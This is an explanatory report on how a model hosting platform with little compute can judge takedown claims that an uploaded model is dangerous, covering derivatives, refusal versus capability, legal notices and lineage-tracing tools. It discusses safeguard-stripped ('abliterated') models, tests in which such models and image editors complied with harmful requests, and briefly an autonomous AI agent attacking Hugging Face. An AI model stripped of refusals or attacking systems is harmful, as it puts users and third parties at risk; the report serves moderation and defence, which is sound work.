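# How a model hosting platform with little compute should assess claims that an uploaded model is dangerous

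## What a hosting platform is asked to decide

A model hosting platform stores AI models uploaded by other people and lets the public download them. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts over 3 million models, along with datasets and small applications, according to its *Hub documentation*. People mostly come for weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline on their own machine and can alter it. The developer who released the model cannot take it back or see what users ask it.

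Platforms also receive takedown requests, which ask them to remove or disable a model. Requests claiming that a model has a dangerous capability are unusually hard to judge. Such a capability can give substantial help with serious harm, such as building biological weapons or exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). A copyright holder can point to the copied work, but someone who says that a model is dangerous is predicting what it would help strangers do. The platform has to decide whether to believe that prediction, often about a model that the uploader made by altering someone else's.

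### What the platform stores

Each model sits in a repository, a folder with a version history. The folder holds the weights, some configuration files and often a model card, a page of documentation from the uploader. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 67% of which had a card. The median card was 238 words long. For the third without a card, a reviewer starts with the files and any tags the uploader added.

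*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on tracing the descent of language models, notes that most open language models are built from other language models. The model they start from is called the base model, or parent. A derivative is any model made from it by fine-tuning, merging, adding an adapter or compressing.

A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further on new data, such as medical questions or a company's support tickets, and published as a full set of changed weights. An adapter serves a similar purpose but takes up much less space, because its maker leaves the base model unchanged and trains and publishes only a small set of additional weights. A takedown request about an adapter therefore concerns a file that does nothing until a user loads it with its base model.

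A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. It has several parent models and no training data of its own, and the person who makes it doesn't need to have trained a model.

Quantised copies are the simplest derivatives. They store the same weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, describes reductions from 32 bits per number to 16, 8, 4 and even 1.58. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, which requires a powerful workstation, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantisation loses some accuracy, but usually not enough to matter in practice.

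Models derived from the same base model form a family. Laufer and colleagues traced the family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and counted 146 derivatives over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies came directly from the base model. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and all the other derivatives descended from those two. If a host removes one model from such a family, the others stay up. Many of them probably have the alleged ability too if it came from the base model.

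The uploader may also know little about the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models for end users. The account named in a request may belong to one of them, who compressed someone else's fine-tune and does not know what went into it. The model's lineage, the record of which models it was made from and how, is also often incomplete.

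### Ability, refusal and advertised purpose

A complaint that a model is dangerous may mean that the model can do something harmful, that it no longer refuses harmful requests, or that its uploader advertises it for harmful uses. Complaints mix these claims, but each needs different evidence.

GLM-5.3 is a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic tested the model in September, it produced successful exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, which is a measure of capability. In separate tests with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. This result measures refusal behaviour, meaning how often a model declines, and can't be used to infer the exploit success rate. In early October, Hugging Face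 took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name said it was for offensive cyber use. Such a name is evidence of what the uploader wants people to use the model for, but not of whether the model can do it.

Refusal is the easiest of the three to measure, so people often use it as a proxy for the other two. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 models whose makers had altered them to reduce refusals, and to five unaltered models. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the altered ones with 80.0%. Another language model graded the responses, counting partial compliance as compliance. The grades measured whether a model went along with a request, not whether its help would have worked. Larger models are generally more capable, but altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied at least as often as models with 70 billion, which suggests that compliance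 is a poor measure of ability.

Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". A sensible first guess is therefore that a safeguard-stripped model (a derivative altered so that it rarely refuses) can do roughly what its base model can do, whatever refusal rate its uploader advertises.

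Refusals do affect harm, because a person with no skills of their own gets more use from a capable model that answers than from one that declines. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar argument in Stokel-Walker's article. He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from giving the result to everybody. Removing a model's refusals does make its capabilities available to more people, but how much that matters still depends on what the model can do.

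Purpose also matters because the rules refer to it. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Under that wording, a weak model with an alarming name breaks the rules, while a capable one with a bland model card may not. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site with similar marketing to the one removed in October, and the company did not respond when asked why it had removed that one but not the others. An alarming description also doesn't always mean that a model's users have bad intentions. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR for *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that people also use models without guardrails to catch criminals and do security research. A host can still settle a request on advertised purpose alone, with little effort. It should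 then record the reason as a breach of its policy, because it has not established whether the model is dangerous.

A model can have a latent ability, meaning one that it does not show in ordinary use or under a simple test. Suppose that a base model learnt Portuguese, and that a railway company then fine-tunes it to answer questions about tickets in English. When a passenger writes in Portuguese, the model politely asks them in English to rephrase. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the model knows no Portuguese. But if the tester showed it three sentences with their translations and asked it to translate a fourth, it might well do so correctly. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability, and the first test involved little of it.

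Documentation can mislead in the same way. Laufer and colleagues found that the languages listed for models drift from many towards English only over successive generations of derived models. Deleting the Portuguese tag from a model's listing does not remove the model's ability to use Portuguese.

### How many models, and how many without safeguards

By Ritch's count, Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026. About one in seven (441,895) were tagged for text generation, and most claims about exploits or weapons advice would concern these models.

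theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports that the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, a gain of roughly 2,400 a day. Fortune (2026) dates Hugging Face's own report on open models to 14 August. If the August figure is from that day, the site has since gained about 3,000 repositories a day. Both rates are net of deletions, so the number of uploads is higher.

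Derivatives account for much of this. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day through the first seven months of the year. Alibaba told Fortune that there were more than 300,000. Presumably Hugging Face and Alibaba define "derivative" differently, or Alibaba counts copies hosted elsewhere. The twofold difference is a reason to be cautious about every count in this field.

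Most models in the catalogue get little use. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A takedown request may therefore concern a widely used model or one that hardly anyone but its uploader has opened.

Counts of models with their safeguards removed need more care, because people quote them as a trend. Models altered by one method of removing refusals are usually labelled "abliterated". NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July. Together, these figures look like a tenfold rise followed by a smaller one.

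These counts measure different things. NPR's two figures share a label, so comparing those two is fair. The July figure covers models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a removal tool, and this wider search could account for all of the extra 500. Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025, ten months earlier, using 18 search terms that included "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay". That higher count doesn't show that the number later fell, because a longer list of terms catches more repositories, and a role-play model may still have all its safeguards.

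The tenfold rise is also an imperfect measure of growth in stripped models. The research behind abliteration dates from 2024, so the starting count of 600 comes from the technique's first months, when models stripped by older methods had other labels. Some of the growth is surely abliteration replacing those methods. Different repositories can also hold versions of the same model. One account held 1,593 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection, or 18.5%, and more than half of the collection used a file format meant for consumer hardware, in which uploaders commonly repackage existing models. However, a search by label can also undercount, because it misses models whose uploaders don't disclose that they stripped them.

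Several thousand repositories, about 0.2% of the site, advertise missing safeguards, and their number has risen steeply since 2024. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track. These figures do not show how many models are dangerous, because many of the repositories hold small models whose base models could not have helped anyone do much harm.

### Who has little compute

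A small host, such as a university archive or a hobbyists' site, may have storage and bandwidth but no graphics processors to spare. A large host has plenty of compute in total but very little for each model. Sokhansanj lacked the resources to run even 50 prompts on all 8,608 repositories, and so tested 20 altered models on one rented machine. Hugging Face has far more resources than a single researcher, but it also receives about 3,000 repositories a day, and properly testing whether a model can write exploits takes far more compute than running 50 prompts. The host can reduce the number of models it tests by examining only those named in takedown requests, but a complainant can easily list 500 models in one request.

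Nvidia's money might change this for one platform. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive promised to keep the site open to every model builder and named safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but he gave no budget or date for that help (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Stokel-Walker describes the purchase as complete, but as of 4 December the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

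So the deal changes nothing for a request that arrives today. If it closes, Hugging Face may be able to afford more testing, but it will also have a conflict of interest. As an Nvidia subsidiary, it would rule on requests to remove models made by Nvidia and its competitors. Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models there. The deal would not help small hosts unless Hugging Face published its test results for others to use.

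Because the host has little compute, it should start with the work that needs the least. It reads what the complainant alleges, works out what the model was made from, and looks for published evaluations of the model or its parent. If these don't settle the claim, it runs a few tests of its own, treats low scores with suspicion, and questions the uploader. Some practices carry over from malware repositories, which have handled dangerous files for much longer. The host then has to decide what to do about the model, knowing that it may remove a harmless one or leave a dangerous one up.

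## Reading the takedown request

A complaint might read, in full, "This model is a cyberweapon, take it down." That is too vague to test. The complainant may mean that the file infects any computer that loads it, that the uploader markets the model to hackers, that someone has removed its refusals, or that it really can break into systems. Before using any compute, a reviewer should find out which is meant and rewrite the complaint as a question about a particular file. This takes a few minutes of reading and perhaps an email, and often nobody needs to run the model afterward.

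### Four kinds of claim

| What the complainant claims | A question the host can answer | What would settle it | Must the host run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file carries malicious code | Does anything in the repository run harmful code when a user loads it? | A scan of the files | No |
| The uploader advertises the model for a forbidden use | Does the name, model card or linked site offer it for something the rules forbid? | The text itself | No |
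| Someone has removed the model's refusals | Does it answer harmful requests that its base model declines? | The uploader's own label, or a few prompts given to both models | Only if the uploader has not said so |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Can it do a named harmful task, and do it better than its base model? | Good evaluations of the model or its base model, or new tests | Often |

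A claim that a model file contains malicious code is a matter of ordinary computer security. Files in some model formats can run code when a user opens them, even if the model itself is harmless. Hugging Face uses a security company, Protect AI, to scan models for such code and shows users the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

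A reviewer can assess a claim about how a model is advertised by reading the model's page, without checking whether the advertisement is true. The reviewer should save a dated copy before contacting anyone, because the uploader can quickly rewrite the page.

A claim that a model's refusals have been removed is usually easy to confirm, because uploaders who remove them often say so in the model's name. But a host can't take a model down for that alone unless it has a rule against such models. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark compares models on both "disposition", roughly how willing a model is to help, and "operational uplift", roughly how much its help would be worth. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the pilot results, including an almost complete absence of guardrails on abliterated models, which have been altered to remove refusals.

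Capability claims are the most likely to need testing, and they are often the vaguest, so the reviewer should ask the complainant to name a task. "Dangerous for cybersecurity" could become "Given a browser with a known flaw, does this model produce a working exploit more often than its base model does?" If the uploaded model does no better than its base model, the complaint is really about the whole model family.

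Hugging Face's report form does little to sort complaints in this way. The company's *Moderation* page lists the reasons a user can choose: ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other. Users can also add a description. Submitting the report opens a public discussion, which lets the uploader respond but is a bad place for evidence of a dangerous capability, because the most convincing evidence would be the harmful output itself. A host would do better to ask complainants which of the four claims they are making and let them send sensitive evidence privately.

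### When a notice gives the host legal knowledge

A complainant may also allege that the model is illegal, which has particular consequences in the EU. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers services that store information for their users, which almost certainly includes sites that store weights. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, note that it also applies to companies based outside the EU. Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that small hosts are exempt from most of its moderation rules but not from Article 16, which covers notices. A university archive therefore has to follow Article 16 too.

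Under Article 16 the host must offer an easy electronic way to send a notice, with room for four things:

- the exact location of the material, normally a web address
- a properly supported explanation of why it is illegal
- the complainant's name and contact details, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the complainant believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

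The exact location matters when a complainant wants a whole family of models removed. One notice can cover several models, but Husovec says it must identify specific items, so "everything made from GLM-5.3" would not be enough. The complainant also can't use a notice to make the host block future copies. The host can't cap the number of notices it accepts just to save itself work, but it can insist on quality, act against people who abuse the system, and look first at complaints from people with a good record. Under the Act, national regulators certify expert "trusted flaggers", whose notices get priority. A host can also give the same priority to others, such as a research group that has been right before.

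Notices matter because they can affect a host's liability. Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal material that users upload if the host doesn't know about the material or acts quickly to remove it on finding out. A notice gives the host that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Husovec gives the example of a copyright notice, which has to explain that a picture is protected, who owns the rights, and why no licence or exception applies. By the same logic, a notice about a model would have to identify the law and explain why that model is illegal under it.

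Few notices about dangerous capabilities could show a host that a model is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or in relation to an activity, so other laws determine what is illegal. For cyber claims, the closest is probably the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, when the distributor intends that use. A general-purpose model that can write exploits probably falls outside the directive, however well it scores on a test. A derivative built and advertised for break-ins might fall inside it, but the host would have to judge the uploader's intent, which is hard to do without that kind of examination.

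Gorwa and Veale wrote in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024) that neither platform regulation nor AI regulation properly covers these platforms. The European Parliament began to fill one gap in June 2026, when it approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create intimate images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The ban was planned to start on 2 December (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The EU appears to have no comparable ban on models that can help write exploits.

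A complainant can prove that a model is dangerous without giving the host knowledge of anything illegal. The host may still remove the model under its own terms, but must then explain the removal to the uploader. Article 16 doesn't cover complaints about breaches of terms. Husovec explains that the Act deliberately separates enforcing public law from enforcing a company's private rules.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects hosts from civil liability for what their users post, even after a complaint. It does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and how courts would apply it to model weights is less certain. Hugging Face follows a separate procedure for copyright claims. If an uploader properly contests a notice, the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record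 of the site's rules. Claims about dangerous capabilities have no such procedure, so whether to remove the model is mostly a matter of contract. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content it has concerns about "at our sole discretion".

### Designed for attacks, or able to help with them

When the law doesn't settle a request, the host has to decide it under its own rules. Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy's two clauses relevant to cyber claims. They prohibit "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and "Content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The second clause gives malware, trojans and viruses as examples.

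The word "designed" refers to the maker's intent, which a capability test doesn't measure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came with weak safeguards. But GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, and the paper notes that its ability to build exploits can also help people who defend systems.

Hugging Face has been one of those defenders. When an autonomous AI agent attacked the company in the summer of 2026, its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's guardrails hindered the work. The team then used GLM-5.2, from the same Chinese developer, to detect the attack and determine its scope (Fortune, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). A rule against every model that could help an attacker might well have excluded GLM-5.2.

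The clause on malicious code is harder to interpret. Weights don't do anything until someone prompts the model. If the clause covers any model that will write malware on request, it covers nearly every good coding model with its refusals removed. It adds little to the clause on design if it covers only models whose makers intended them for malware. The clause is in a list with cryptomining and the manipulation of site statistics, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of files that attack the platform or its users.

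A broader clause of the policy, in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, allows Hugging Face to moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". Hugging Face could use this clause against a model that is merely able to help with attacks, but uploaders cannot know in advance when it will. The clause also makes consent a core value, which is useful for judging sexual images but not much help with exploits.

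GitHub, which hosts software as well as models, has a more practical rule for AI tools that make synthetic media. It prohibits projects that are designed to create, or encourage people to create, terrorist propaganda, child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges whether a project breaks the rule by its context, including how it is configured and marketed, according to *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. Hugging Face similarly promised in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* to consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

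A reviewer can check most of this without running anything. A menacing name is fairly weak evidence that a model was designed to do harm, since an uploader can choose any name. Training data full of malware, or a built-in instruction telling the model to break into whatever target the user names, would be much stronger evidence.

### GPT-4chan and the removal of October 2026

In the summer of 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open language model, on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hate. He ran a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

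Gorwa and Veale report that a graduate student then tried the demo four times with harmless tweets as starting text, and posted the results on the model's discussion page. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers argued that the model had already caused harm or very likely would, and that Kilcher had meant to cause controversy.

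Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment. He still offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked all access to the model.

The student's evidence was easy to produce and convincing, but Hugging Face had no content policy to compare it with. The dispute was about which uses the site should allow, so more testing would not have resolved it. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a researcher building a filter for toxic speech might want this one. Delangue's offer would have stopped people who could only use the demo from running the model, but left the weights available to a determined harasser. That might be a sensible compromise if casual misuse is the main worry.

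The company announced an updated content policy a year later in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), where it wrote that the risks of AI models require deeper analysis than those of static content.

By October 2026, Hugging Face had written rules, but its decisions were still hard to follow. It took down the GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for offensive cyber use, but weeks later, in November, the uploader still had several models on the site labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker. One was another stripped version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before they could get its files, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

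Other accounts offered similarly marketed models, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose creators described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. They said that in tests it had generated working ransomware, keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and tools for brute-force attacks. Their claim about its abilities is unverified, but they were also using it to advertise the model. On a plain reading of "designed", this model looks at least as clear a breach as the model Hugging Face removed.

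Hugging Face did not explain the difference, so nobody outside the company can tell which rule it applied or whether it tested anything. Other hosts therefore can't treat the removal as a precedent for either removing stripped models or leaving them up.

### Claims that one output can settle

Some claims about what a model can do are far easier to check than cyber claims. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published a test by Bouchaud and Semenzin of the models behind the leading image-editing tools on Hugging Face's Spaces, which are small applications that people can use in a browser. To minimise harm, they used an AI-generated picture of a person. They gave each model one plain request to undress the person and did not try to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

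One image was enough because the image itself is the harm. Anyone can see whether the tool has undressed the person, without comparing the result to a base model or test score. Hugging Face's policy prohibits generating sexual content without explicit consent, so a reviewer can check the image directly against the rule. Settling a complaint about one of those seven would have taken about as much compute as generating one image.

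The test can show that a model will make such an edit, but it can't show that a model never will. The two models that did not comply might have done so if the request had been worded differently. A successful edit also doesn't show what people use the tool for, since someone could be editing a photo of themselves.

To study use separately, Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of the 1,081 different requests they collected, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. A host can gather such evidence only about tools that run on its own machines, not about downloaded weights.

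They also checked for safeguards without running the tools, by having a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request. The language model could have misread some of the code, which would affect these figures, but a reviewer handling one complaint could read that Space's code themselves.

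Claims that a model can write exploits are harder to check, because a reviewer can't tell whether the code works by reading it. Someone has to set up the vulnerable program on an isolated machine and run the model's code against it, probably over many attempts, because a model that fails once may succeed later. Biological claims are harder still. A hosting platform can't test a laboratory protocol, and a plausible answer may contain an error that only a specialist would notice. For both kinds of claim, the host should look for evidence that somebody else has already gathered. It first has to find out what the model was made from, so that it can tell which evidence applies.

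## Finding out what the model was made from

Suppose the request concerns a model with 8 billion weights and an almost empty model card. To identify its parent, the reviewer can compare its files with those of known models, read what the uploader declared, compare samples of the weights, or compare the models' outputs. These checks are listed from least to most work, and the reviewer can stop as soon as one gives a clear answer.

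### Matching files

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. A host that stores the hash of every file can check almost instantly whether a new upload matches a file it already has. Many storage systems calculate hashes anyway, to avoid keeping the same file twice.

Matches are common. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on reducing the storage that models need, reports about 1.18 million exact duplicates among 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face. More than 500,000 repositories, roughly a third of the site at the time, held at least one duplicate, often because a user had uploaded an existing model unchanged. If all the weight files in the disputed repository match those of a known model, it is that model under another name, and the reviewer has finished. Every file has to match because developers often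 split a large model across several files, and somebody may have altered only one.

Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so whole-file hashes can't show what a modified file still shares with the original (*TensorDex*, 2026). The storage system in *ZipLLM* avoids this by separately hashing each tensor, which is one block of weights, such as a single matrix in a layer. If someone retrained only the last few layers of a model, the tensor hashes for the earlier layers would still match the parent's.

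However, many fine-tunes change every layer slightly, and quantisation rounds nearly every number, so few hashes will match after either change. A match is close to proof, but a reviewer can conclude almost nothing from the lack of one.

### What the uploader declared

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir note in *modelDNA* (2026). In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the roughly 1.5 million models then on the site named a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a later count of 568,496 out of 1,922,385, or 29.6%, so the share has not noticeably grown. Some of the other models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, but nobody knows how many are undeclared derivatives.

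Counts of missing model cards disagree more. Horwitz and colleagues give the share of models with no card as over 50% in one place and over 60% in another, while a later count by Laufer and colleagues put it at a third. Documentation may have improved, though partly because software generates some of the cards. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A derivative's card is also about half as long as its parent's. Models with no declared family are far more likely to lack a card, and they are the models for which a reviewer most needs one.

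Popular models are not reliably better documented than others. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found that information about limitations and responsible use was often thin or absent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong.

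Even so, the reviewer should read whatever text there is, because uploaders often name the parent there even when they leave the field blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost their structured fields. A simple program that picked the first model name in each card found the right parent 54.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the first guess of a method trained on the network of relations between models. A person would probably do better than the program, since they can tell "trained from" and "compared with" apart.

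An adapter's configuration file normally names the base model it needs. People who merge models often publish the recipe, which lists the parent models and their proportions. A full model's configuration gives the number of layers and the size of each. If these differ from the alleged parent's, the model is not an ordinary fine-tune of it, though someone may have made it from that parent by adding or removing layers. A match is weak evidence that the model came from the alleged parent, because developers reuse each other's designs. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same number and size of layers as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

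A declared parent can also be wrong. Ritch compared 101 declared parents with the actual weights and found two that did not fit. A few other models were related to their declared parent but closer to another model. Eight of them listed Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, but were far closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before that training. This could matter for a complaint about missing refusals, because the base version may never have learnt to refuse much.

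These may all be honest mistakes, but some people have a reason to lie. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses developers who falsely present their own model as the parent of a successful one to gain credit for it. Unless someone the host trusts has cryptographically signed the declaration, it is only text that an uploader typed in. The host should check the declaration against the weights before basing a decision on it.

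### Comparing samples of the weights

Two models trained from different random starting points end up with unrelated weights, even if they produce similar text. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. A reviewer can therefore often identify the model an upload was fine-tuned from by comparing their weights, without running either model.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, does this with a small part of each file. It first reads the header, which lists the tensors and where each one starts. It then takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, about half a million numbers, from each large matrix. The matrix's role, layer and size determine the positions of the blocks, so the tool takes numbers from the same places in any two models of the same shape. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes over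 an ordinary internet connection and doesn't require a graphics processor. A host with the file on its own disk wouldn't have to download anything.

The simplest of the tool's four comparisons is the cosine between the two samples, which are lists of numbers a and b. It is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ divided by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the lists are the same or differ only in scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For a copy of Mistral-7B quantised to 4 bits, Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

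The other comparisons use the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of some matrices, which stay the same when someone rotates or reorders a matrix. The tool combines all four comparisons into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. If it can't make one of the comparisons, it uses a value typical of unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of a relationship.

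Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose developers had documented the parent model. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test and reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66.

This is a good result on a small test. A tool that wrongly matched nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would have a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them. The unrelated pair that scored 0.66 falls within the tool's "suggestive" range, so a host shouldn't act on that label. The test didn't include wrong parents from the right family, such as a later version of the same base model, which are harder to tell from the true parent. When two relatives fit about equally well, the tool reports a tie.

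It can only identify a parent that is among the 37 base models in its reference collection. It also found no parent for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a model from 32 layers to 48. It still finds the right parent for a copy quantised to 4 bits or fewer, but it may be unable to distinguish that copy from a light fine-tune.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Merges are harder to trace because they have several parent models. A complainant might say that someone merged a model trained for hacking into a popular chatbot, and the host would want to know whether that is true and how much of the merge comes from the hacking model.

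An example with two weights shows how modelDNA gets its answer. Suppose the weights are 0.50 and 0.20 in the base model. One parent changed only the first, to 0.54, and the other changed only the second, to 0.30. If the merge has 0.53 and 0.225, it contains three quarters of the first parent's change and one quarter of the second's, so its maker mixed the parents 75 to 25.

Real parents change millions of weights, and their changes overlap. The tool calculates which mix of the parents' samples comes closest to the merge's sample, using proportions that must add up to one. This constraint makes the tool compare changes from the base model, as in the example, and the changes from separate training runs usually have little in common. The calculation would fail without the constraint, because fine-tunes of the same base model are so alike that their samples have cosines of 0.99 or more.

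Bin Adil and Aamir checked this against merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In another merge, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the proportions varied from layer to layer. The tool's estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published proportions.

However, the tool didn't confirm that Monarch-7B was a merge. It requires a mixture to remove at least 30% of the difference left by the best single parent, and this one removed only 21.9%. Two of the parents had nearly identical changes, and the merging method added noise by randomly discarding parts of the changes. Lowering the threshold would be risky because an ordinary, unmerged fine-tune can reach about 25%.

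The reviewer also has to supply the list of possible parents, and a bad list gives misleading proportions. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B off the list but included some of its older ancestors, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent. When they put the parent back, the tool assigned it 100%. A complaint that names the suspected parents therefore saves the host a lot of work. Even correct proportions describe only the weights, so a model that is 30% hacking fine-tune may have more or less than 30% of that fine-tune's hacking skill.

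### Comparing models of different shapes

Ritch's tool, Spanner, uses all the weights rather than a sample. It can compare models that have different shapes or that divide text into different tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. It describes each layer by how it relates tokens to one another, using only tokens that all the models share. It then calculates an angle between the two models' sets of layers, from 0 for a perfect match to about 1.571 radians, a right angle, for models with nothing in common. Duplicating layers or reordering the units inside them doesn't change the result.

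This costs little. Ritch estimates that comparing every pair among 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would take about 17 hours and $30 on one rented graphics processor, or 3 cents a model, not counting download time. A host wouldn't need to download models it already stores, but it would still have to read about 16 terabytes of files.

AWM, a rival method, would take 86 days and $3,704 for the same job. It was slightly more accurate on a benchmark its developers assembled, but it only works for models that use the same tokens. AWM takes about 15 seconds and less than a cent per pair of models, so a host that is investigating one complaint and already suspects a particular parent can run either method. The difference in time and price matters mainly for surveying a whole site.

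In Ritch's strictest test, Spanner had to separate 83 documented parent–child pairs from pairs of models made by different laboratories. It found 98.8% of the true pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the others. It missed only Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a much larger model and then training it to imitate other models. When Ritch also counted models from the same laboratory as unrelated unless their documentation linked them, the share of true pairs that Spanner found fell to 94.0%.

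A 1% false match rate is fine for checking one suspected parent, but a search across many possible parents needs a stricter threshold. If a reviewer compares an unrelated upload with 37 possible parents at the 1% rate, and the errors are independent, there is about a 31% chance of at least one false match.

Ritch also ran PhyloLM, an older method that compares only what models write. The table gives the median distance for several relationships. A lower distance means the models are closer, and the two methods use different scales.

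| Relationship | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantised copy | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tune | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
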